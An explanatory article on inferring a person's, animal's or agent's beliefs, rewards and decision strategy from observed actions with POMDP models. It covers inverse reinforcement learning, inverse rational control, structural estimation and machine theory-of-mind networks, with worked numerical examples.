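# Inferring a Person's or Agent's Decision Strategy from Its Actions with POMDP Models

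## What is inferred, and from what

Psychologists, economists and computer scientists often want to know why someone acted a certain way when they have little evidence besides the actions. One approach is to model how an agent (a person, an animal or an AI system) chooses what to do, leave some of the model's settings open, and ask which settings would make the observed actions probable. A common choice is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which describes how an agent acts over time when it cannot see the true state of the world and has to rely on uncertain cues.

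Suppose someone who has lost a phone searches the bedroom, then the kitchen, then the bedroom again. They may have forgotten the first search. They may remember it but distrust it, since a phone under a blanket is easy to miss. Or they may trust it well enough but find it easier to search the bedroom again than to go out to the car. An observer (the researcher or program trying to explain the behaviour) sees the same actions in every case. A POMDP can represent memory, trust in one's own observations and the effort of each action, so the observer can express the explanations as different settings of one model and compare them.

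### The parts of a POMDP

The standard account in artificial intelligence comes from Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*. Their opening example is a robot in a large office building. It has a map, but it sometimes overshoots when it moves, and a corridor sometimes looks to it like a corner. The model of such a problem has these parts:

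- a set of states *s* that the world can be in (where the robot is, or where the phone is);
- a set of actions *a*;
- transition probabilities T(s, a, s′), the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*;
- a set of cues *o*, with probabilities O(s′, a, o) of receiving each cue after action *a* has led to *s′*;
- rewards R(s, a), which are negative where an action has a cost;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

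The agent tries to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where rₜ is the reward at step *t*. Discounting by γ has the same effect as the process ending after each step with probability 1 − γ. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

A robot that responded only to its latest cue would do the same thing in every corridor that looked alike. To do better it needs some memory of what it has done and seen, and in a POMDP that memory takes the form of a belief: a probability *b(s)* for each possible state. After each action and cue the agent revises its belief by Bayes' rule:

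b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum gives the probability of each new state after the action and before the cue arrives, based on the old belief. Multiplying by O gives more weight to the states in which that cue was likely. The division only makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Kaelbling and colleagues work through an example of a robot in a corridor of four squares, with the goal at the third. The other three look identical. A move succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a robot that would hit an end wall stays put. At first the robot gives each of the three plain squares a probability of one third. It moves east and does not see the goal. It would probably have reached the goal from the second square, so it is unlikely to have started there, and its probabilities for the four squares become 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After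 it moves east again without seeing the goal, the probability of the last square rises to 0.736, so the robot has largely worked out where it is from two observations that are each almost uninformative alone.

A correctly computed belief holds everything in the agent's history that bears on the present state. The agent can therefore treat the belief itself as the state, and since it always knows its own belief, the problem becomes an ordinary, fully observable decision process over beliefs. The value of an action is then

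Q(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | a, b) max Q(b′, a′)

where *b′* is the belief that would follow cue *o*, and the maximum runs over the next action *a′*. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action for each belief. Looking for information needs no separate treatment here. Reading a sign on the wall earns nothing at the time, but it can lead to beliefs from which the agent chooses better.

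Kaelbling and colleagues point out that, oddly, the agent in this construction appears to earn reward merely for believing that it is in a good state. They answer that the agent computes its belief from a correct model of the world, so the reward it expects is, on average, the reward it gets. An engineer building a robot can reasonably assume that the agent's model is correct, but an observer trying to explain a stranger's behaviour cannot.

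### The world, the agent's model and the observer's model

If the agent's model of the world may be wrong, the observer has to distinguish three things. The true world has the actual transition and cue probabilities. The agent's internal model is its assumptions about those probabilities, which it uses to compute its beliefs and plans. The observer's model of the agent contains a range of candidate internal models, rewards, and limits.

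Invented numbers for the lost phone example show how much the internal model matters. Suppose the person initially gives the bedroom a probability of 0.5, the kitchen 0.3 and the car 0.2, and a search of the right place finds the phone four times in five. After searching the bedroom and then the kitchen without success, someone who knows this success rate should put the bedroom at 0.28 and the car at 0.56. Someone who thinks a search succeeds only half the time puts the bedroom at 0.42 and the car at 0.33, and goes back to the bedroom. Someone who knows the true success rate but has forgotten the first search also goes back, because they put the bedroom at 0.66. Even a person with a good memory and an accurate model will try the bedroom first if searching the car takes more than twice as much effort, because the bedroom then offers a better chance of success per unit of effort.

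A Medical Xpress article (2020) on the work of the neuroscientist Xaq Pitkow describes a hunting animal that wrongly thinks the noises around it come from many different animals, so it keeps scanning its surroundings to pinpoint one of them. This behaviour is rational given the animal's beliefs, even though it is a poor choice given the facts. *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020) builds on the same notion of rationality, in which an agent acts to maximise its own rewards according to its own understanding of the task.

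*Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) uses one set of parameters for the world and another for the agent. The test case was a simulated animal foraging at two boxes. Food appeared and disappeared out of sight, and a coloured light gave a rough hint of whether any was there. The probability of food appearing in the first box was 0.15 per time step, but the animal planned as if it were 0.2. The animal also assigned private penalties to travelling and to pressing the button that opened a box. The observer had set the true rates and had to infer the ones the animal assumed.

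The observer always sees the actions, but what else the observer sees varies between applications. Wu and colleagues assumed that the experimenter also sees every cue the animal receives, which is reasonable when most of the uncertainty comes from the ambiguous light and little from noise in the animal's senses. *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* (Straub, Rothkopf and Diedrichsen, 2022) reanalysed experiments in which people followed a drifting blob on a screen with a mouse cursor. A computer positioned the blob, so the researcher knew exactly where it was, while the person had only a blurred impression of it. The researcher could not see that impression, which served as the cue, so the calculation has to average over all the impressions the person might have had.

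*Structural Estimation of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chang, Garcia and colleagues, 2020) considers a third arrangement, in which neither a maintenance manager nor an outside modeller knows an engine's true condition, but both see the same indirect signs of it, such as mileage. The manager also has some private reasons at the time of each decision that the modeller never learns. Because both see the same signs, the modeller can take any candidate settings and recompute, step by step, the belief that a manager with those settings would have held.

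Sometimes the cue is the agent's report about its own mind. *Altered predictive control during memory suppression in PTSD* uses an approach called "observing the observer", in which one part of the model describes how a person forms beliefs and another describes how those beliefs lead to responses. The participants tried to keep a memory out of mind and reported whether it had intruded. The model treats each report as the input from which the person forms an expectation about the next intrusion.

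In all these cases, the researcher cannot observe the agent's beliefs or subjective rewards. Even a researcher who pays participants for hitting a target does not know how much they dislike the effort.

### What a hidden pattern can be

"Cognitive pattern" can refer to several parts of the agent's model. One possibility is a mistaken internal model. When Straub and colleagues fitted their models to three people tracking the blob, the estimates implied that two of them expected it to have a velocity, meaning that it would tend to keep moving in the same direction. The blob actually moved by independent random steps, and someone who expects it to have a velocity will tend to overshoot it.

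The pattern may instead come from the agent's rewards, meaning what it wants and what it finds unpleasant or tiring. It may also come from a cognitive bound, a limit on memory, attention or planning. The simulated forager could hold only a fixed number of levels of belief about each box. Wu and colleagues introduced this limit partly to make the computation manageable, but they also thought it realistic, since an animal can hardly tell 70 per cent confidence from 80. Rewards and bounds are not sharply distinct. Straub and colleagues call an actor "bounded" when large movements carry an internal penalty, but in a POMDP such a penalty is part of the reward.

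Finally, the pattern may be a strategy, a recognisable way of deciding such as planning several steps ahead or repeating whatever last worked. Some strategies involve no beliefs about the world, and an observer who considers only planners will describe them badly. *Decoding behavior with minimal and interpretable agent models* (Nicoletti and Celani, 2026) presents a method that needs no prior knowledge of the agent's mechanism or environment, so it does not have to assume that the agent plans. It reconstructs a decision process from behaviour as a small set of internal states, each of which takes in sensory information and determines what the agent does. The method reproduced the behaviour of artificial agents exactly, and Nicoletti and Celani then applied it to rats and mice. It does not label the internal states, so someone still has to decide whether a given state amounts to a belief,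 a habit or something else.

Allowing for only one of these possibilities is risky. An earlier analysis of the tracking data had one free parameter, the blur in the person's perception, so every delay and wobble of the hand counted as blur. Leaving out the faintest of the targets, Straub and colleagues found that this model's estimate of blur was on average 3.46 times that from a conventional test of the same people. Adding effort costs, unsteady movement and a possibly mistaken internal model lowered the ratio to 2.39, which is still high enough to show that the model is missing something.

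### Where the inverse problem comes from

Ordinary planning computes the best actions from a model and a set of rewards. Researchers in three fields separately came to study the inverse problem of inferring the model and the rewards from actions.

Economists call this work structural estimation, and the classic case is Rust (1987), *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*. Rust studied the decisions of Harold Zurcher, superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, using ten years of monthly mileage readings and engine replacements for 104 buses. From these Rust tried to infer what Zurcher expected to happen to the engines, what running them cost, and how much customer goodwill he thought a breakdown would lose. For example, replacing an engine cost about 25 per cent more on the newer buses than on the 1975 model, yet Zurcher replaced the newer engines about 57,600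 miles sooner. Rust reasoned that their operating costs presumably rose faster with use. But without records of breakdowns or actual maintenance spending, Rust could not separate Zurcher's ordinary costs from his worries about goodwill, and had to estimate a combined cost.

Rust assumed that Zurcher knew the full state of each bus, including its recorded mileage. Chang and colleagues modelled the same data with a POMDP in which the engine's real condition was hidden from Zurcher too. The log-likelihood improved by 17.7 per cent. They also found that buses with engines believed to be in worse condition covered fewer miles and cost more to maintain. A model with a hidden variable has more freedom to fit the data, so the improvement alone cannot establish that Zurcher reasoned about a hidden engine condition.

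Computer scientists took up the problem under the name inverse reinforcement learning. Rawat and Rust's *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it to Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which defines the task as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The 2000 paper suggests using the result to teach a machine a skill by example or to find out what a natural system is optimising.

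The cognitive scientists, by contrast, were studying the observer. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) begins with a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns and runs back the other way. She may have changed her mind, finished an errand such as posting a letter, or just be moving erratically. People come up with such explanations easily, and Baker and colleagues proposed that they do it by running a model of rational planning in reverse. To test this, they compared the model's inferences with those of people who watched animated figures move through simple mazes. Each figure always knew the maze's layout, so its beliefs were correct and only its goal was uncertain. Later work removed that restriction. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) describes inverse planning as inverting a POMDP, which gives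 a probability for each combination of goal and belief, and credits this form to a 2017 paper by Baker and others.

The economic and computational versions turned out to have the same mathematics. Both fields had to account for real agents that do not always take the action a model ranks highest. Economists supposed that the agent responds to small private shocks that the observer cannot see, while computer scientists supposed that the agent gains something from varying its choices. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that under matching assumptions about scale the two accounts give identical choice probabilities, so no record of states and actions could distinguish them.

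The aims remained different. Economists mostly want to predict what people would do under conditions that have never occurred. Rawat and Rust cite a model of car ownership in Denmark that was fitted to behaviour under the country's very high tax on new cars and used to predict the effect of lowering it. Machine learning researchers usually want a system to act well. The largest published application Rawat and Rust know of learned route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of the recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Such a system can succeed if travellers like its routes, even if the preferences it infers are not the ones they hold.

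According to Wu and colleagues, inverse reinforcement learning had usually taken the workings of the world as known and inferred the rewards, while the related field of inverse optimal control assumed the rewards and inferred the agent's internal model. Earlier attempts to learn both had dealt only with agents that could see the full state of the world. Wu and colleagues designed their method for the harder case, in which the agent sees only part of the world, may misunderstand how it works, and has preferences the observer does not know.

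## How actions give evidence about hidden beliefs and aims

An action is evidence about an agent to the extent that some explanations of the agent make it more probable than others do. To explain actions with a POMDP, an observer must work out how the agent would have planned under each candidate explanation, calculate how probable that planning makes the actions the agent took, and then compare the candidates using Bayes' rule.

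### From candidate settings to a posterior

θ stands for one complete set of candidate settings: the transition and cue probabilities the agent assumes, its rewards, its limits, and how consistently it takes the better action. The calculation below assumes, for now, that the observer sees every cue the agent receives.

1. Begin with the belief that an agent with settings θ would have at the start.
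2. After each action and cue, update that belief by Bayes' rule, using the probabilities in θ in place of the true ones.
3. At each step, compute the value Q(b, a) of every available action, again using θ.
4. Turn those values into a probability for each action.
5. Multiply together the probabilities of the actions the agent took.
6. Multiply the result by the prior probability of θ. After doing the same for every other candidate, rescale the results so that they add up to one.

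Step 4 usually relies on the soft choice rule, also known as Boltzmann or softmax choice:

P(a | b, θ) = exp(β Q(b, a)) ÷ Σₐ′ exp(β Q(b, a′))

The number β is the inverse temperature. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always taking the best action. The model has to allow for lapses because otherwise each candidate explanation would give probability zero to every action except the best one, and a single slip by the agent would permanently rule out the correct explanation.

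The product in step 5 is the likelihood of θ, and step 6 gives the posterior:

L(θ) = P(a₁ | b₁, θ) × P(a₂ | b₂, θ) × … × P(a_T | b_T, θ)

P(θ | actions, cues) = P(θ) L(θ) ÷ Σ P(θ′) L(θ′)

The observer can also update after every action rather than only at the end. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) does this for characters in an animation. Every hypothesis about their goals starts with the same probability, and each move changes those probabilities. *MMToM-QA* (2024), a set of questions about people's goals and beliefs, requires comparing only two hypotheses at a time, each pairing a goal with a belief. The denominator of the posterior cancels when one hypothesis's probability is divided by the other's. The resulting ratio depends on how well each hypothesis predicts the latest action and the earlier ones, and on how plausible the supposed belief is given what the person believed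 a moment before.

Because the soft choice rule divides by a sum over all the available actions, the options an agent passes up also count as evidence. People reasoned this way in one of the maze experiments by Baker and colleagues. Sixteen participants watched a figure walk around a wall towards three marked places, and rated how likely each was to be its goal. When the wall was solid, the route around it was about the shortest way to both A and B, and people rated the two about equally. When the wall had a gap that gave a shorter route to B, people rated B lower as soon as the figure went around, since a figure heading for B would have used the gap. The model produces the same pattern because the gap lowers the probability of the longer route for an agent that wants B and hardly changes it for one that wants A.

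The choice of β affects which explanations the observer will accept. Baker and colleagues note that a high β fits efficient paths very well and erratic ones very badly, while a low β fits most paths moderately well but none closely. Their simplest model gives each figure one fixed goal, so it can only explain someone who turns round in the street as a very noisy walker. Models that also allow changes of mind or errands on the way can offer better explanations. The observer has to include those possibilities from the start, because no amount of data can raise a prior probability of zero.

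The observer can also use the posterior to predict the next action, by averaging each possible action's probability across the candidates and weighting each candidate by its posterior probability. An observer who is unsure between two candidates can therefore still predict confidently when both imply the same action.

### A worked example

Suppose an object is equally likely to be on the left or the right. A cue points left, and the agent guesses a side, winning 1 point if correct and losing 1 if wrong. The observer sees the cue and the guess and wants to know how much the agent trusts such cues. The observer considers two candidate models of the agent, both with an inverse temperature of 1.

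| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability the agent assumes | 80% | 60% |
| Belief that the object is on the left | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Value of guessing left | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| Value of guessing right | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Probability of guessing left | 0.769 | 0.599 |
| Probability of guessing right | 0.231 | 0.401 |

The value of guessing left is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, which for A is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The soft choice rule then gives a probability of exp(0.6) ÷ (exp(0.6) + exp(−0.6)) = 0.769 for guessing left.

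If the observer began with even odds and the agent guesses left, the probability of A becomes 0.769 ÷ (0.769 + 0.599) = 0.56. The shift is small because B would probably have guessed left as well. If the agent follows the cue in five independent rounds, each with a new object and a new cue, the observer multiplies the odds by 0.769 ÷ 0.599 five times. The odds of A become about 3.5 to 1, a probability of 0.78.

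A guess against the cue is stronger evidence, lowering the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.37. Four guesses with the cue and one against it leave the probability at 0.61. An agent that really is A guesses against the cue in nearly a quarter of rounds, so the evidence takes about 46 rounds on average to reach 20 to 1 in A's favour. Observers of simple choices therefore often need many repetitions, even when they know exactly what the candidates are.

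How much a guess reveals also depends on how consistently the agent acts. With a higher inverse temperature of 5, which makes the agent more consistent, A would follow the cue 99.8 per cent of the time and B 88 per cent. One guess with the cue would then raise the probability of A only to 0.53, while one guess against it would lower it to 0.02. The observer has to know the inverse temperature, or estimate it along with the other unknowns, before deciding how much a surprising action should count.

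### When the observer cannot see the cues

Now suppose that the observer does not see the cue but learns afterwards where the object was. Suppose also that the cues really are right 80 per cent of the time, so that B underrates them. If the object was on the left, a left guess could have come about in two ways. Either the cue pointed left and the agent followed it, or the cue pointed right and the agent went against it. The observer has to add up both:

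- for A, 0.8 × 0.769 + 0.2 × 0.231 = 0.661;
- for B, 0.8 × 0.599 + 0.2 × 0.401 = 0.559.

One correct guess now raises the probability from 0.5 to only 0.54, and five correct guesses raise it to 0.70 instead of 0.78. If the observer also never learns where the object was, the guesses carry no information, because both agents guess left half the time. The probability then stays at 0.5 however many rounds the observer watches.

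Over a longer sequence, the observer has to consider every history of cues the agent might have received:

L(θ) = Σ Pr(o₁ | s₁) P(a₁ | b₁, θ) × … × Pr(o_T | s_T) P(a_T | b_T, θ)

The sum runs over all possible histories o₁ … o_T, and each belief *b* is the one an agent with settings θ would have reached after the cues so far. A history gets more weight if the true states made its cues likely and if it would have led the agent to act as it did. The true transition probabilities also belong in the product, but they are the same for every candidate and cancel out.

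The formula does not specify where the cue probabilities come from. Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, treat the noise in an animal's cues as arising within its nervous system, where no experimenter can measure it. They use the same parameters for the actual noise and the noise the animal assumes, which assumes that the animal knows how unreliable its senses are. In the example above, B's cues would then actually be right only 60 per cent of the time, and one correct guess would move the odds to 0.56 instead of 0.54. This small difference comes entirely from an assumption that the observer cannot check against the guesses alone.

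The agent's belief can also be random even when the cues are fixed. A person may forget a cue or combine several carelessly, so two people with the same settings and the same cues can form different beliefs. An observer who sees every cue therefore still can't tell what the agent believes, and the sum must cover possible beliefs as well as possible cues.

Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics of the Human Sensorimotor System*, worked this out for reaching movements. They assume the experimenter records where the hand goes but sees neither the motor commands nor what the person perceives, and their model adds random noise to the person's estimate of where things are. In the model, the hand's next position depends only on its present position and the present command, but to the experimenter it seems to depend on everything that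 has happened so far, because all of it may have influenced the person's estimate.

Schultheis and colleagues track a probability distribution over what the person might currently estimate. At each step they use this distribution to predict the person's next position and next estimate together. The predicted probability of the position the hand actually reached is that step's contribution to the likelihood. They then use that position to narrow down what the person's new estimate could be. Larger commands produce noisier movements, which makes the exact distribution unmanageable, so at every step they replace it with a bell curve that has the same mean and spread. The method also gives the experimenter a running estimate of the person's belief and of how uncertain that estimate is.

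*Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems* (Straub, Koeppl and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to movements that do not follow linear equations. The method treats the equations as approximately linear around each point and can still compute the likelihood in a single pass through the data. The quality of the result depends on how well these linear approximations and normal distributions describe the agent, which varies from task to task.

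### Ways of computing the sum, and what they cost

If there are two possible cues at each step, 20 steps allow about a million histories and 50 steps about 10¹⁵. Exact summation is still possible when many of those histories lead to the same belief. For example, if the object stays where it is and all the cues are equally reliable, the agent's belief depends only on how many more cues have pointed left than right, so it can have only 21 values after 20 cues. At each step, the observer can merge the histories that lead to the same belief and store one probability for each belief. The number of multiplications grows at most in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the number of possible beliefs. For ten possible beliefs and 1,000 steps, that is about 100,000 multiplications, which a computer does almost instantly.

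Wu and colleagues could use this kind of summation because their simulated forager's beliefs came in fixed levels. They treat the belief as the hidden state of a hidden Markov model, a standard statistical model of a process that moves between unobserved states. They fit the model by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between working out the probable beliefs under the current settings and adjusting the settings to fit those beliefs. The method is efficient, but it returns a single set of settings with no measure of uncertainty, and that set may be better than similar ones without being the best overall. Exact summation also quickly needs much more computation as the task grows, since ten levels of belief about each of six boxes make a million combinations.

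When beliefs are continuous, the observer can draw a sample of possible histories and average over those. Kwon and colleagues used 50 sampled histories of cues and beliefs at a time. Planning often takes more computation than summing over histories, because the observer has to solve the agent's whole decision problem again for every new candidate θ. To avoid this, they trained one pair of neural networks on the entire range of θ values. One network returns the best action for a given belief and θ, and the other returns that action's value. Training takes a long time, but afterwards the observer can try a new candidate without planning from scratch.

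A particle filter samples possible histories, using each action as it arrives to guide the sampling. It maintains many simulated agents, called particles, each with its own cues and belief. When the real agent acts, the filter copies the particles that had given that action a high probability and discards many of the others. The average probability across the particles estimates that step's contribution to the likelihood. For each candidate, the amount of computation is proportional to the number of particles times the number of steps. The estimate is noisy, so two runs on the same data give different likelihoods. After a long sequence, most of the surviving particles descend from a few early ones, so the filter estimates the agent's initial beliefs poorly. Nested versions run a filter over candidate settings with another filter over beliefs inside it, which multiplies the computation.

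All of these methods need a formula for the probability of each action, but simulation-based inference requires only a program that can imitate the agent. The observer picks settings, runs the program, and checks whether the simulated behaviour resembles the real one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data* (Kangasrääsiö and Kaski, 2017) compares this approach directly with exact summation. Its motivating example is a commuter, Alice, who chooses her route to work partly for the scenery. An observer knows only how long her journeys take and wants to know what scenery she likes.

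In the experiment, an agent crossed a grid to reach its centre, and different kinds of terrain carried different penalties. The observer saw the starting square and the number of steps. The exact method added up the probabilities of all the paths that could have produced each observation. A Monte Carlo method simulated 1,000 paths for each candidate and averaged the probability of the observation over them. The third method was approximate Bayesian computation, which estimates how often each candidate's simulated data come within a chosen distance of the real data.

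On grids of 9 by 9 and 11 by 11 squares, Kangasrääsiö and Kaski found no statistically significant difference in how accurately the three methods recovered the costs. The number of possible paths grows exponentially with their length, so they had to leave out paths of more than 12 steps to make the exact method feasible. The approximate methods still worked on larger grids where the exact method could not run. These results are encouraging, but the agents in the experiment planned the way the simulator assumed, and each comparison used 30 simulated cases.

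They also applied approximate Bayesian computation to real people searching for an item in a computer menu, using only the time each search took. The estimates were sensible, with each glance lasting about 260 milliseconds. When the item was present, the fitted model predicted an average search time of 980 milliseconds, and the observed average was 970. But it also predicted 3.1 eye movements per search in that condition, while people made 2.2. The number of eye movements had not been used in the fit. A model can therefore match the data used to fit it and still be wrong about how people produced them.

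In approximate Bayesian computation, the observer must choose how to measure the similarity between simulated and observed behaviour, and how similar they must be. The computation also usually has to be repeated for each new dataset. Newer methods train a neural network on simulated behaviour to map data directly to a posterior. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) calls an algorithm amortised if, after it has run once, it can handle any new observation without heavy computation. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) reports that one such method, neural posterior estimation, takes milliseconds per observation. Related methods train a network to learn the likelihood instead, but then need further sampling that can take seconds or minutes. According to *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026), researchers now often use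 these methods even when they could compute the likelihood directly, because the heavy computation is done in advance.

This makes most sense for an observer who wants to analyse thousands of people with the same model, or to respond while a person is still acting. For one participant and a small model, exact summation takes less computation and adds no approximation error. A trained network is also limited by its simulations. If the real agent behaves unlike any simulated one, the network will still return a posterior, possibly a confident one.

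### Training a network to do the inference

In simulation-based inference, the researcher still writes a program that describes how the agent decides. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) introduced another approach, in which a neural network is trained on the behavior of many agents and learns how to predict them. "Theory of mind" is psychologists' term for the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others. Rabinowitz and colleagues wanted an observer that could quickly assess an unfamiliar agent, and they thought that hand-written models would become unmanageable as agents grew more complex.

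The network ToMnet has three parts. The first condenses an agent's behaviour in past episodes into a short list of numbers that describe the agent's character. The second does the same with the current episode so far, to describe the agent's present state of mind. The third combines both descriptions to predict the agent's next action, the object it will eventually take, and the squares it will visit. The agents moved through mazes of 11 by 11 squares. ToMnet's input included the whole maze and every move, but not the agents' rewards, policies or identities.

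In the first test, each agent moved at random with its own fixed probabilities, so the researchers could compute the ideal Bayesian prediction. The network's predictions closely matched it. The network predicted new agents best when they came from the kind of population it had trained on, so that population had in effect become its prior. Such a network therefore contains assumptions about agents, as a hand-written model does, but they are harder to inspect.

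Later tests used agents that pursued goals. In one, most agents had a favourite object and would travel to get it, while a fifth were penalised so heavily for moving that they generally took whatever was nearest. If an agent had gone out of its way for an object once, ToMnet predicted that it would do so again from anywhere in a new maze. If the agent had taken the nearest object, ToMnet predicted a preference for that object with much less confidence. It had learned from examples to account for both an agent's preferences and its penalty for moving.

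The test of false beliefs used neural-network agents that could see only part of the maze. Each agent had to visit a marked square before going to its favourite object, and when it reached the square there was a 10 per cent chance that the objects would swap places. If the swap happened out of sight, the agent carried on towards where it had last seen its favourite. ToMnet could see every swap, and it correctly predicted that distant swaps would affect the agent less than nearby ones. Its predictions were less exact about where the agent's vision ended, and somewhat overestimated the effect of distant swaps. It made similar predictions even after training on episodes without swaps, so it must have learned the connection between seeing and acting from ordinary behaviour.

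Predicting what a mistaken agent will do is easier than stating what it believes. To infer beliefs, Rabinowitz and colleagues trained the agents to report where they thought each object was, then trained ToMnet to predict those reports from the agents' behaviour. The reports and actions came from the same internal memory, but the reports did not drive the actions. ToMnet therefore learned to predict what an agent would report, which may differ from whatever guided its movements.

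ToMnet's descriptions clearly separated blind agents from those that saw an area of 3 by 3 squares, but hardly distinguished agents that saw 7 by 7 from agents that saw 9 by 9. Rabinowitz and colleagues suggest that the agents' past behaviour gave little evidence to separate the last two kinds, or that separating them would have barely improved the network's predictions. More training might fix the second problem, but if the two kinds behave the same way, no observer can tell them apart. Nor could any observer learn which object a blind agent preferred, because the agent could not see the objects to choose between them. The network fell back on its prior, as an exact Bayesian calculation would have.

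ToMnet learns descriptions of agents that are lists of unlabeled numbers, so an observer cannot simply look up what an agent believes or predict what it would do if it believed something else. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, built a network to make both possible. They simulated pedestrians who walk to one of 24 places in six categories, such as food, study and exercise. Each pedestrian has lasting preferences and a list of places they believe are closed. All the places are in fact open, so these beliefs are all false. The pedestrian picks a category, then a place within it that they think is open, and takes close to the shortest route.

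The network receives ten of the pedestrian's past walks, five recent ones, and the beginning of the current one. It first estimates how much the pedestrian likes each place and how likely they are to think it is open. It then predicts the destination from only these two estimates and a summary of the current walk. Doering and colleagues call this a bottleneck because information from earlier walks can affect the prediction only through the estimated beliefs and desires. They trained the network on 2,040 walks by 15 simulated pedestrians, using the correct beliefs and desires from the simulator.

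They compared it with five alternatives. The simplest ranks places by how often the pedestrian has gone there. Another is Bayesian inverse planning with a model of movement that closely matches the simulator, which serves as an approximate upper limit. The other three are neural networks. The first takes only the current walk as input, and the second also takes the earlier walks. The third takes the same input as the second and has the same training on beliefs and desires, but no bottleneck. The table gives the percentage of destinations identified correctly for combinations of false beliefs that did not occur in training. Random guessing would score about 4 per cent.

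| | Familiar pedestrians, half the walk seen | Familiar pedestrians, whole walk seen | New pedestrians, half the walk seen | New pedestrians, whole walk seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past visits only | 13.3 | 13.3 | 14.2 | 14.2 |
| Bayesian inverse planning | 34.0 | 94.4 | 39.8 | 94.2 |
| Network, current walk only | 25.8 | 42.5 | 27.5 | 43.8 |
| Network, with earlier walks | 26.3 | 41.3 | 28.3 | 41.5 |
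| Same, trained on beliefs and desires | 28.5 | 43.6 | 28.8 | 44.9 |
| Network with bottleneck | 34.4 | 51.9 | 38.0 | 55.9 |

When half the walk is visible, the network with the bottleneck does about as well as inverse planning, although it has no built-in model of how pedestrians move. When the whole walk is visible, it does much worse. The inverse planner can use the fact that a nearly shortest route points to one destination, while the network averages over all the steps, which reduces the influence of the last one.

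The bottleneck's lead over the other networks is less secure than it appears in the table. In another comparison, with five training runs for each network, the network averaged 25.3 per cent on the ordinary test walks without a bottleneck and 19.6 per cent with one. The two were about equal when the simulated pedestrians held more false beliefs. Doering and colleagues therefore claim only that the bottleneck is competitive, and that its real advantage is letting an observer read and edit the beliefs and desires.

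The network recovers desires much better than beliefs. It correctly inferred 76.1 per cent of the pedestrians' beliefs about whether places were open or closed. A program that called every place open would have scored 86.5 per cent, because pedestrians believed only about 13.5 per cent of places to be closed. A fairer measure is the F1 score for the places believed closed, which penalises both missed places and false alarms. The network scored 0.39, while calling every place closed would score 0.24. With more false beliefs in the simulation, the network's score rose to 0.52, which Doering and colleagues take as a sign that the main problem was a shortage of examples. But calling every place closed would then score 0.46, so the network's margin shrank from 0.15 to 0.06.

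Editing the network's estimates gave similar results. When the researchers replaced a pedestrian's estimated desires with a liking for another category, the predicted probability of going to that category rose by 0.13 to 0.34 on average. Marking the true destination as closed lowered its predicted probability by only about 0.02. The researchers also made the same kinds of change to the simulated pedestrian and compared its new destination with the network's predictions after the edit. The network's first choice matched the new destination in 6 to 22 per cent of cases, and its top five included it in 33 to 47 per cent. These matches were more frequent than chance, but too few for the network to reliably predict what a person would do with different beliefs.

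The network learned beliefs and desires from the simulator's own records, so Doering and colleagues do not claim that it could have discovered them from movement alone. No such records exist for real people, so they suggest looking for substitutes. For example, if travellers change their route only after an operator announces a closure, that would indicate when they came to believe that a station was shut. The researchers expect such signals to be noisy for any one person and useful mainly across many people.

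## Inferring a mistaken model of the world and the agent's rewards

Inverse rational control assumes that an agent does whatever would work best if its internal model of the world were correct. The observer searches for the internal model and rewards that together make the agent's actions most probable, without needing a record of what the agent believes.

Xaq Pitkow, one of the method's inventors, describes it in an interview, *Extracting rational thoughts from behaviour* (Cashin-Garbutt, 2021). The researchers use a large family of artificial agents, each following the policy that would be best in a different world. They give every agent the animal's task and find the one that behaves most like the animal. They then attribute that agent's assumptions, rewards and beliefs at each moment to the animal.

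The observer estimates the agent's assumptions and rewards together because either can explain the same behavior. For example, an animal that seldom opens a food box may think food is scarce or may dislike pressing the button.

### How the algorithm works

Wu and colleagues wrote the first version for the task with two food boxes. They calculate how likely the agent's belief about a box is to move from one fixed level to another after a given action and colour cue. They also let the belief drift into neighbouring levels, to allow for some randomness in how the agent updates it. Opening a box resets the belief about it to zero, because the agent eats any food inside.

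In the expectation step, the algorithm uses its current guess at the settings, θ_old, to compute how probable each belief is at each moment, given the whole record of actions and cues. Later actions therefore help to infer earlier beliefs. For example, an agent that walks over to a box and opens it probably already expected food there when it set out.

In the maximisation step, the algorithm changes θ so as to increase

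𝒬(θ, θ_old) = Σₜ ⟨ log P(aₜ | bₜ, θ) + log P(bₜ₊₁ | bₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁, θ) ⟩ + terms that do not contain θ

The angle brackets stand for an average over the possible beliefs, weighted by the probabilities from the expectation step. The term for actions depends on both the rates the agent assumes and its rewards. The term for beliefs depends only on the assumed rates, because the agent's rewards don't affect how it updates its beliefs, so all the evidence about rewards comes from its actions. The true rates at which food appears are in the terms without θ.

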